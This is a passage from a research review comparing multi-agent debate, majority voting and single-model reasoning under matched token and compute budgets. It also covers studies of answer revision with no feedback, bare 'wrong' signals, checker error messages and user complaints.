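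On FRAMES, a test of questions that require several facts, this made debate look much better than the single model, with a score of 64.9% against 36.8%. At a requested 500 tokens, the single model logged 494 thinking tokens and its score rose to 60.0%, so debate's lead shrank from 28 points to six. Thinking tokens don't explain the remaining six points, because the debate logged only 315.

The logged token counts may be unreliable. When 10,000 tokens were requested on MuSiQue, a harder test of the same kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported usage averaged 1,687 tokens, but the reasoning it displayed came to only about 359. That was hardly more than it displayed when 1,000 were requested. Tran and Kiela suspect that the reported count includes reasoning the interface never shows. They matched the requested budgets instead, because those were the only quantity they could set.

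Even a working token limit sets only a maximum, so two methods with the same limit can use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the open model Qwen3-30B used 1,462 thinking tokens alone and 4,465 in a debate. The single model scored slightly higher despite using fewer tokens, which strengthens the case against debate. On the same test with a limit of 5,000, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone, with 4,644 tokens logged in debate and 1,526 alone. Prompting the single model to consider several readings of the question raised its use to 2,260 tokens and its score to 45.5%.

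PACE measures computation by the token limit that both methods share, and on that basis counts 32 of the team results in Tran and Kiela's tables as gains. If computation is measured by logged token use instead, the Gemini result at 5,000 tokens should count as undecided, and others may too.

### Matching computation or matching communication

A test can also fix the total length of each participant's messages. In *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models play cooperative games in which each player holds information the other needs, such as a picture or a chess position. Each player may send 128 tokens in total, as one message of 128 tokens in a two-turn game or eight messages of 16 tokens in a 16-turn game.

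This design was chosen because players can always split a long message into short ones and ignore the replies in between. Ideal players would therefore never do worse with more turns, and would do better if the replies helped them decide what to say next. For the models tested, extra turns mostly brought no improvement.

Thinking doesn't count towards the 128 tokens, and Eisenstein and colleagues say that they match communication, not computation. A player who sends eight messages can think eight times and rereads the conversation each time. If scores had risen with the number of turns, the extra thinking could have been the reason. A flat score is easier to interpret, at least where the players used their turns, because they could compute more and still didn't improve.

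The models seemed to count words rather than tokens when given a token limit, so the prompt stated the real limit divided by 1.3. Players still regularly exceeded the limit in chess, and the software cut their messages short.

Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens toward their budget. They didn't count the messages their agents sent, which the MT-PingEval budget covers, or the computation used to read those messages. Their budget is suitable for testing whether a team reasons better than one model with the same amount of thinking, but it can't show whether a team communicates efficiently. Neither design counts all the computation that a long conversation requires.

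### How the matched resource can reverse a verdict

In a theory published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues count reading and thinking against the same window of tokens. They model an agent's accuracy as a ceiling multiplied by gᵃ / (gᵃ + hᵃ), where g is the number of tokens left for thinking, h is the value of g at which the agent reaches half its ceiling, and a sets how steeply accuracy rises.

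In the earlier example, the question has 200 tokens and each of the four messages has 400. Suppose that h is 600 tokens, a is 3, and reading the messages raises the ceiling from 80% to 85%.

| What the two methods share | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 thinking tokens, with reading free | 77% | 82% |
| A window of 2,000 tokens | 77% | 3% |
| A window of 8,000 tokens | 80% | 85% |

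The messages are equally good in all three rows, but reading them does far more harm than good in the small window. Real results partly followed the same pattern. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings, and its lead was largest in small windows and almost vanished in a large one. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues, who gave each agent a separate context, found that debate did better than voting.

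The same trade-off limits the size of a group, because each new agent adds a vote but leaves the others less computation for reasoning. For one small model on grade-school problems, the theoretical best size is about five agents, and agents in a group of eight had too little computation left for reasoning.

In a 2026 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kim and colleagues reported that teams of agents no longer help once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, they gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations on tasks that involve tools, such as editing code. Tran and Kiela held thinking tokens equal, and their results show no such threshold.

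The matched resource could explain this, since a limit on iterations doesn't limit how many tokens each one uses, but the tasks also differ. Editing code is a long sequence of steps in which one agent's mistake can spoil the next agent's work, while Tran and Kiela asked questions with short factual answers. The part of Kim and colleagues' data that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi could re-examine is also small, with 20 tasks per score. Separating these explanations would require running the same teams on the same tasks under both limits.

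## Experiments on debate between models that share the same evidence

In most experiments on debate, all agents read only the same question, so they can offer one another arguments but no new facts. Choi and colleagues tested whether the arguments help by comparing a debate among five copies of a model with a vote over their opening answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. Debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points compared with voting on the opening answers.

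### Small models and equal numbers of replies

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a similar comparison on 23 open models, most of them small. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine replies, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers. Four of the five tasks had 100 questions each. In the fifth, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked each claim against a reference article.

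| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Claims in biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

On the first four tasks, debate scored 3 to 7 points higher than a single answer wherever the single answer left room for improvement. Nine independent answers gained about as much or more while using less than a third as many tokens in total. The biography row is harder to interpret because the control pooled claims from nine separate texts and had no final answers to vote on.

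The discussions corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Agents went from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Teams of identical models also overturned 43% of wrong opening majorities, which they could not have done by copying the most popular answer. But a vote among three agents that have read one another's work is less accurate than a vote among nine that have not. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test on ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

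*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-round debate between three agents with a vote over six answers. The outcome depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, debate solved 2 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and voting solved 7. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 81.2% on grade-school problems with debate and 88.8% with voting. QwQ-32B, the strongest of the four models, scored about 97% on the same grade-school problems with either method.

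The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 91.8% in debate and 83.6% by voting, but its baseline is suspiciously low. A single answer from the model scored only 64.8%, while Chen and colleagues got 90.4% on grade-school problems from Qwen2.5-7B with four calls and no discussion. If the prompt or the required answer format caused errors in the first round, a second round would have let the model fix its formatting, and the gain would have little to do with argument.

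### One model against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela used a different control, a single model that thinks once with the whole team's thinking-token limit. They tested five designs:

- A planner splits the question into steps, and workers solve them in order.
- A planner hands out separate subtasks that workers solve in parallel.
- Workers take different roles, such as solver, fact finder and sceptic.
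- Two debaters answer and then criticise each other, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
- Several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions, from FRAMES and MuSiQue, require several linked facts. The table gives averages over all four models and both tests.

| Thinking-token limit | One model | Debate | Workers in sequence |
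|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

At 100 tokens, neither method produced useful reasoning, and Gemini Pro overshot the limit by much more in teams than alone. From 500 tokens up, the single model was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. Debate was the most consistent of the team designs, and by 10,000 tokens it trailed the single model by 0.6 points.

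The effect of debate differs greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model scored 41.7% alone and 36.0% in debate, while Gemini Pro scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% in debate. Gemini Pro also tends to leave much of its token budget unused when it works alone, so it is hard to attribute its higher debate score to the debate itself.

Tran and Kiela tested Gemini Flash with 1,000 tokens on 1,175 questions. The single model correctly answered 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single model missed. The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single model's. This helped when the single model had stopped searching too early, but hurt when the team drifted from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the team missed, the right answer appeared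 in its reasoning but not in its final reply.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared debate and voting by the number of tokens used instead of the number of replies. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options in many academic subjects. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used about 30% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate. This rules out a large gain from debate on these questions, but a small gain or a small loss is still possible.

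In a placebo condition, the agents read messages about a completely different question, cut or repeated to the usual length. They scored 55.0%, 1.7 points lower than agents that read relevant arguments, a difference of about four questions out of 250.

Debate had a much larger effect on agreement than on accuracy. After a debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who trusted unanimous answers would therefore be misled about seven times as often after a debate. For an expert using the system, this may matter more than a point or two of accuracy, because disagreement between answers is an easy way to tell that a question needs a closer look.

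### The audit of nine studies

The same paper collects results from nine published studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Across 474 comparisons with either a vote or a baseline under a matched limit, the multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower on average, and it did not score higher in 74% of them. On average, it scored 5.1 points lower than votes and 1.2 points lower than baselines with a matched limit.

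Five of the studies reported both a single quick answer and a vote for the same tasks, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single answer were larger than the expected noise. Weak baselines therefore explain part of the apparent success of debate, and small test sets explain much of the rest.

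Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine studies are not a random sample. Six of them were sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems, so the −4.2-point figure does not show how often such systems help in general. Studies that introduce a new method have the opposite bias. Ke and colleagues reported that their method beat their own baselines by 8.9 points, but in a later audit the same method trailed by 2.4 points.

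One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the average deficit shrinks from 4.2 to 2.9 points. In eight of the nine studies, debate scored lower on average than votes or matched baselines. In the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, it scored 2.0 points higher on average.

### The strongest results for debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, estimated how long each method would occupy the hardware, including the time to move the model's weights in and out of memory. They tested 34 configurations of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, a vote over ten answers scored 68.7%, and a debate with four agents and two rounds scored 70.0%.

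A design called mixture-of-agents scored highest, at 71.4%. Several instances propose answers, another layer of instances reads those answers and writes new ones, and a final instance combines the last layer's work. Unlike debaters, the instances don't accumulate text from earlier rounds, so adding layers doesn't lengthen what each one reads.

This is the best evidence that communication helps at comparable compute, because voting had stopped improving at about ten answers and more votes would probably not have closed the gap. But the margins are small, and with 1,000 questions the 95% interval around a score of 70% extends almost three points either way. Each figure is also the best of several configurations tested on the same questions, which favors methods with more settings to try. Using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points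 below voting on MMLU-Pro at equal tokens. A model may need to be fairly capable to combine other answers better than a simple count does.

Wunderlich and colleagues also found that extra computation helped most on hard questions. On questions where single answers were correct less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% at the largest budgets. These figures are averages over all the methods they tested, including voting, so they support using more computation on hard questions but provide little evidence about whether to use it for discussion.

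Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, asked GPT-4o to infer product details, such as the neckline of a dress, from a picture and a title. They reported scores of 87.9% for two agents debating over five rounds, 86.7% for a vote over ten answers and 85.7% for a single answer. The debate and the vote used the same number of model calls. But elsewhere the paper gives 86.8% for the same five-round debate, which is practically level with the vote. The higher figure matches the result of picking the best round separately for each product category, which requires knowing the correct answers.

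A two-round debate is better evidence for the method, since it scored 87.4% with only four calls. It beat the ten-answer vote by about 12 of 1,610 products. More agents didn't help, since five agents over two rounds used ten calls, as many as the vote, and scored 86.2%.

Other researchers have tried to improve debate by limiting what the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a filter that passes on the replies that disagree most with one another and with the majority. Agents also see the previous vote and a confidence score for each reply. Averaged over six tasks, this method beat a majority vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison didn't hold the methods to the same computing budget, so extra computation could account for the gain. In the same tests, ordinary debate beat the vote with two of the models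 and lost to it with the other two.

In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports that debate helped models of middling ability, hurt weak ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, and did no better than voting when the models were near the state of the art. The vote used only three answers, which makes it a weak baseline. In *MADIAVE*, weak models improved more than strong ones, but the paper tested voting only with GPT-4o, so part of the weak models' gain may have come from getting more than one attempt. These results don't show a single level of ability at which debate starts to help.

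### Collaboration and mixed-model teams

Chen and colleagues attributed much of debate's poor record to its rules. They compared three sets of rules using their pairs of models that looked for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In competitive debate, each model defended an assigned verdict before a judge. In consensus debate, the two models tried to agree. In the new collaborative version, the models had to supply evidence the other had missed, accept correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. They also had to quote their evidence, and software checked that the quotations matched the source exactly.

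Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, collaborative debate scored 83.5, consensus debate 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. Competitive debaters often misread the task's requirements in their own favour or made overconfident claims, and consensus debaters tended to repeat each other.

Collaborative debate also outperformed repeated voting by either model alone at the same number of tokens, about 14,700. Voting with both models levelled off at about 82 after 28 calls. These controls are better than those in most studies that found benefits from debate, so the result is hard to dismiss as an effect of extra computation.

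The gain over one model may still overstate what the conversation added. The F2 score penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms, so it favours a system that flags more responses. In a single run with the same pair, F2 rose by 4.1 points over the better model alone, while F1, which weights the two kinds of error equally, rose by 1.4. The quotation check is also a limited outside verifier, which the voting models did not have.

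Collaborative debate between two smaller models brought no gain on grade-school mathematics. On AIME, the two models solved 6 of 30 problems when debating with 16 calls, compared with 4 for the better model alone. With 4 or 8 calls, they solved 3.

Ferreira and colleagues tested debate between different models on a larger scale, using 80 teams of three, and compared it with taking nine votes from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and debate also trailed by one point on a second set of questions. Debate won 83 of 320 comparisons. Teams of five, made up of four different models and a duplicate of one of them, did about as well by debating as by voting.

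Mixing the models was still worthwhile. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points. Debate raised accuracy by an average of 13.5 points in those cases, and voting by the same models raised it by 16.4. The benefit came from having several models and did not depend on debate.

Less agreement between models doesn't guarantee a better vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the models' patterns of right and wrong answers fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. Pairing unequal models can also do harm. In Huang and Caragea's experiment, the weak model improved, but the strong one often abandoned right answers.

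Assigning personas is an easier way to make agents differ, but it lowered accuracy in the small models. Giving three copies nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on grade-school problems and 7.3 on commonsense questions. Very different personas lowered it less, so the instruction to play a part seems to have caused the loss, and variety reduced that loss slightly.

### Damaged and overlong contexts

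Tran and Kiela used Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue to test their prediction that noise in the context favours teams. They corrupted the text in four ways, always with 1,000 thinking tokens. The single model stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. The team was also ahead when they masked 70% of the tokens.

The team beat the single model when the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, but few experts would submit such a document. The single model stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to ordinary use. The team also worked through a plan step by step rather than debating, so its win is not evidence for debate.

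Long contexts can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that transcripts from five reasoning models sometimes filled the context window, leaving no space for a final reply, and the grader marked the empty answer wrong. Debate at first trailed voting by 1.84 points in the relevant comparison, but after the researchers reran the affected tests with a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points. For Qwen3.5-27B on a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger window raised the score from 24% to 82%.

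Such crowding is a real drawback of debate under the fixed context window used by Nguyen and colleagues. Where the window can grow, the empty replies result from a server setting, and a tester should count them before blaming the discussion.

### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the article that reported the 45% threshold, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and computation limits. The tasks required acting as well as answering, and included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game. In some teams a coordinator assigned and checked the work, in others the agents talked directly to each other, and in others they worked separately until the end.

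The results ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% in financial analysis, for agents with a coordinator, to a relative loss of 70% in planning, for agents that worked separately. A relative gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. Agents that talked directly to each other gained 9.2% on web research. In planning, every kind of team lost at least 39%. Financial questions break into parts that different agents can handle, while each move in a plan depends on the moves before it. Coordination also left too little computation for planning.

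Teams also amplified errors less when a coordinator checked results before combining them. By the paper's measure, these teams amplified errors by a factor of 4.4, compared with 17.2 for teams of separate agents.

These gains are consistent with the poor results of debate on exam questions, because these agents don't all have the same evidence. Each one searches, opens files or runs programs, so it finds information the others haven't seen. A team can also divide the work, which debaters answering one short question cannot do.

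The 45% threshold is a tendency in these tasks, and the formula for revision rounds gives no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of held-out configurations.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a smaller test that is closer to everyday professional work. A system that divided value-added tax questions among several agents scored 83.0%, while a single agent scored 76.5% with a longer prompt meant to match the system's token use. The longer prompt improved the single agent's score by at most one point, which suggests that dividing the work helped. But the test had only 40 cases, so the gap amounts to fewer than three cases, and the result counts as inconclusive under the rule fixed in advance.

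### Newer and stronger models

None of these accuracy tests used a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini versions on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking, but they didn't include debate. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, both the single model and the sequential team scored higher with each stronger version, and the single model usually stayed slightly ahead.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested more recent models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, on 50 political and social questions. The models chose from fixed options, argued with one another, and reported their choice after every turn. Instructions to be friendly or hostile changed how much agreement the models expressed, but had much less effect on their choices. At their last turn, the models still held their original option in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

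How firmly models keep their answers to opinion questions is a poor guide to how firmly they keep factual answers, because no argument can prove an opinion wrong. A model might keep its political opinions when challenged but correct its algebra when someone points out an error. If current models did keep factual answers as firmly as opinions, discussion could change a model's accuracy by only a few points in either direction, and the result of a debate would be close to a vote on the opening answers.

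The gains from debate may shrink further in stronger models, because models that get most questions right have fewer mistakes to fix and long private reasoning already gives them a chance to reconsider. But a stronger model may also be better at telling a good argument from a bad one, which would raise the accuracy at which discussion stops helping. Ferreira and colleagues found weak evidence of this in the largest model they studied, Llama 4 Scout. Teams of the model with very different personas beat nine votes by four questions out of 100 on one test and by two on another, though Ferreira and colleagues call this an anecdote.

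The comparison with voting is also hard to apply to much expert work. Votes can combine multiple-choice letters or numbers, but two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a sentence. For open-ended answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with a single call that reads several independent attempts and selects or combines them, with both methods using the same total number of tokens. The large experiments on exam questions did not make that comparison for proofs, so they do not show whether a critic that finds a gap in a proof is more useful than another attempt at writing one.

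## Experiments on revising an answer with and without outside feedback

Feedback from a test suite, a user or a teacher can give a model new information, but identical models debating an exam question can exchange only what each could have worked out alone. Researchers have tried feedback ranging from a bare request to revise to a critique from a model that has access to the worked solution, and the gains vary greatly with the type of feedback.

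### No feedback

Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models made their answers worse when they reviewed them without outside feedback. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essays from the California bar exam, essay questions from Korean universities, and mathematics and statistics problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies all of them. After each answer, the model received a fixed prompt to stop if it saw nothing left to refine and otherwise to keep refining, up to a fifth answer.

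| Model | Answers that pass, first → fifth | Checklist items met, first → fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% → 31.3% | 72.5% → 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% → 29.1% | 53.4% → 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% → 21.8% | 67.9% → 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% → 20.8% | 64.5% → 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% → 7.9% | 44.8% → 34.5% |

Gemini's gain was 18 problems out of 1,000. Its answers met slightly fewer checklist items at the end than at the start, so it completed some nearly correct answers and damaged others. Law was an exception to the general pattern, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 5.0.

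An extra turn may involve little new thinking. DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer thinking tokens on its second answer than on its first, and by the third it mostly confirmed that its earlier reasoning was consistent. In the second answer, it lost about 6% of the checklist items it had met and gained only 3% of those it had missed. In the third, it lost about 43% and gained only 14%. Because these rates changed so much, the simple formula for revision rounds, which assumes constant rates, would have predicted this model's decline badly.

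Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *FinLFQA* with eight older models, including GPT-4o, on questions about company reports. Refinement improved the answers only when it was guided by outside feedback, although it did make the models' code more likely to run.

RefineBench tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may be better at reviewing their own work. GPT-5.5 Pro's repairs to its sum-product proofs are weak evidence of this.

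### "Wrong, try again"

On a multiple-choice test, being told only that an answer is wrong can help a great deal. Suppose someone guesses blindly at a question with ten options and hears "wrong" after each miss. If they never repeat a guess, they find the answer within k tries with probability k/10, so five tries succeed half the time.

| How the tester scores a blind guesser | Score |
|---|---|
| One guess | 10% |
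| A majority vote over five independent guesses | 10% |
| Five independent guesses, with credit if any is right | 41% |
| Five guesses, with "wrong" after each miss | 50% |

The last two methods both use the answer key to pick the right guess. One scores nine points higher because it doesn't repeat guesses.

A model that knows the answer to 60% of ten-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest would score 64% on a single-turn test. After five rounds of "wrong, try again" it would score 80%. A tester might attribute the extra 16 points to reflection, even though the model's reasoning hasn't improved. The five-round score therefore can't be compared directly with a single-turn score. A fairer control would ask for five different options in one message and give credit if any is right, because blind guessing would score 50% under either method.

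Learning that an attempt failed leaks much less information when there are many possible answers. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) consider a faulty program with 1,000 equally likely candidate fixes, only one of which is correct. Finding it takes about 10 bits of information, and a failed attempt reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.0014 bits because it rules out one candidate.

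Models don't make full use of being told that an answer is wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry wrong answers for up to ten rounds. Llama 4 Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, reached about 86% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science whose questions normally have four options. Trying each option in turn would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt. On multiple-choice tests, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

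Training on this kind of message doesn't seem to help much either. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. In the single-turn version, the model had one attempt and earned a reward if its answer was right. In the multi-turn versions, it could try again after being told that its answer was wrong and that it should reflect. The two kinds of training gave about the same accuracy when the test allowed eight turns, but multi-turn training gave lower accuracy when the test allowed only one.

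A likely reason is that rewarding any eventual right answer gives a model little incentive to be right on the first try. The deficit shrank when the reward fell with each extra try, from 1 for the first to 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The experiment used one small model and one easy test, so it is weak evidence of how a frontier model would respond to the same training.

Liu and colleagues also found that the model with single-turn training scored about as well in eight separate attempts as in an eight-turn conversation. They ran these tests at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from word choice, so eight separate attempts amount to little more than one. The seven rounds of "try again" in the conversation therefore seem to have added very little.

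### Error messages from a checker

A test suite can report that a program crashed, or that it returned 7 where the test expected 9. Lean can report the line where a proof fails. This feedback contains no human knowledge of how to solve the problem. A program test does contain the correct output for a particular input, but that output is part of what the task asks for and doesn't reveal a method.

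The useful comparison is between repairing a failed program and writing a fresh one, with the same checker deciding when to stop, because a checker can also pick a working program out of many independent attempts. Olausson and colleagues made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They found that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples once they accounted for the compute it used, and that GPT-4 benefited from repair much more than GPT-3.5 did.

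In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the parts of the repair message. Three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for 378 Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. On each retry, the model saw either the task alone or the task with additional material.

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
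| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the smallest model the test output appears to raise its score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points and uses twice as many output tokens compared with fresh attempts. Adding details of the failure to the notice that the program was wrong made no measurable difference.

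Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency to make small edits to a failed program when the whole approach is wrong. Models that saw their own program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt had no detectable effect, so the longer prompt probably did not cause the loss. The loss was greatest for models with poor first attempts and nearly disappeared for the 7B model, as one would expect if it comes from holding on to a bad start.

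İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on harder cases, the 290 combinations of a model and a task in which eight earlier samples had all failed. With four more attempts at each, the models solved 26 by sampling afresh, 8 when shown their failed code, and 26 when also shown the facts from the failed test. Replacing those facts with generic remarks reduced the number to 11. Unlike in Verma's experiment, the test output helped, but only enough to undo the harm of showing the failed code. İşcan also reports that the advantage of facts over generic remarks reversed in a small separate sample, so the disagreement between the two experiments may be partly noise.

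Repair seems to work better with larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent samples on 164 short Python problems.

| Model | Repair | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The largest of these gaps is six problems. The two methods also ran at different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for sampling, so the gaps may not be due to the error messages.

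Arimbur also reports that, with the 70B model, repair used 112,000 tokens and sampling used 231,000. The difference probably comes from the stopping rule. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, which works out to about 236 calls of 475 tokens each. Sampling apparently drew all five programs for every problem, or 820 programs of about 280 tokens each. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 250 calls and 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

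The success of repair also depends on the kind of error. In Arimbur's tests, repair eventually fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong result. A crash usually happens close to the fault, so it gives more information about where the fault is than a wrong result does.

Adnan and Kuhn tried to supply the missing information with a trace, a copy of the program annotated with the values its variables took during the failed run. They first had four Qwen2.5 models attempt repairs from ordinary error messages, then selected the tasks on which the programs still gave wrong results. They allowed up to six more calls per task and compared two ways of using them. In one, the model wrote a fresh program on each call, and in the other, it wrote one fresh program and then made up to five repairs with a trace.

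On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, 1,014 such failures remained across the four models. Fresh sampling solved 227 of them (22.4%) and repair with a trace solved 299 (29.5%). The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for repair, which is still above the rate for sampling. The gap was small for the 7B model, where repair solved 93 and sampling 84, and larger for the 72B model, where repair solved 58 and sampling 34. Models also resubmitted an unchanged program less often, in 8% of repairs instead of 28%.

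This is the best result for checker feedback at an equal number of calls, but the gain is modest. Across all of BigCodeBench, repair with a trace raised accuracy to 78.4%, compared with 76.8% for fresh sampling, though the prompts with traces were longer. On competitive programming problems, fresh sampling solved 29 of 449 remaining failures and repair with a trace solved 22. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that models more often choose the wrong algorithm on these problems, in which case the trace shows them a correct implementation of that algorithm.

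The same dependence on the first attempt appears in Lean. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a test on one theorem that started from ten different wrong proofs. The model tried to repair each proof five times, with up to 32 rounds per try. It could usually fix some of the proofs within a few rounds, and results varied more between starting proofs than between repeated tries on the same proof. The proposed method therefore keeps the best proof so far instead of automatically replacing it with the latest revision.

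Evidence from Lean also favours repair. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated repair was much more efficient than independent sampling. *Compile to Compress* (2026) compared the text of proofs from the two methods and found that, for most problems, repair produced a statistically different set of proofs. The paper's interpretation is that repair reaches proofs that direct sampling is unlikely to find. That may be right, but anchoring would also make repaired proofs differ from fresh ones, even if they were no better. Counting the theorems each method solves with equal compute is a more direct test.

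### Complaints from users

A user can point out a problem that no test suite would catch. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a model's answer. They kept only objections that would apply to anyone asking the same question. This rules out cases where, for example, a user asks for a recipe and later mentions that it must be vegan. A model then tried to improve each answer with or without seeing the objection.

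| Model and data | Problems fixed without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The larger model found most of the problems without the user's help. The objection let it fix nearly two-thirds of the problems it would otherwise have missed, compared with a little over a third for the smaller model.

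These rates without feedback look far better than the results in RefineBench, but the tasks are very different. Fixing one problem is much easier than meeting ten criteria at once. The models were also revising other systems' answers rather than looking for faults in their own reasoning.

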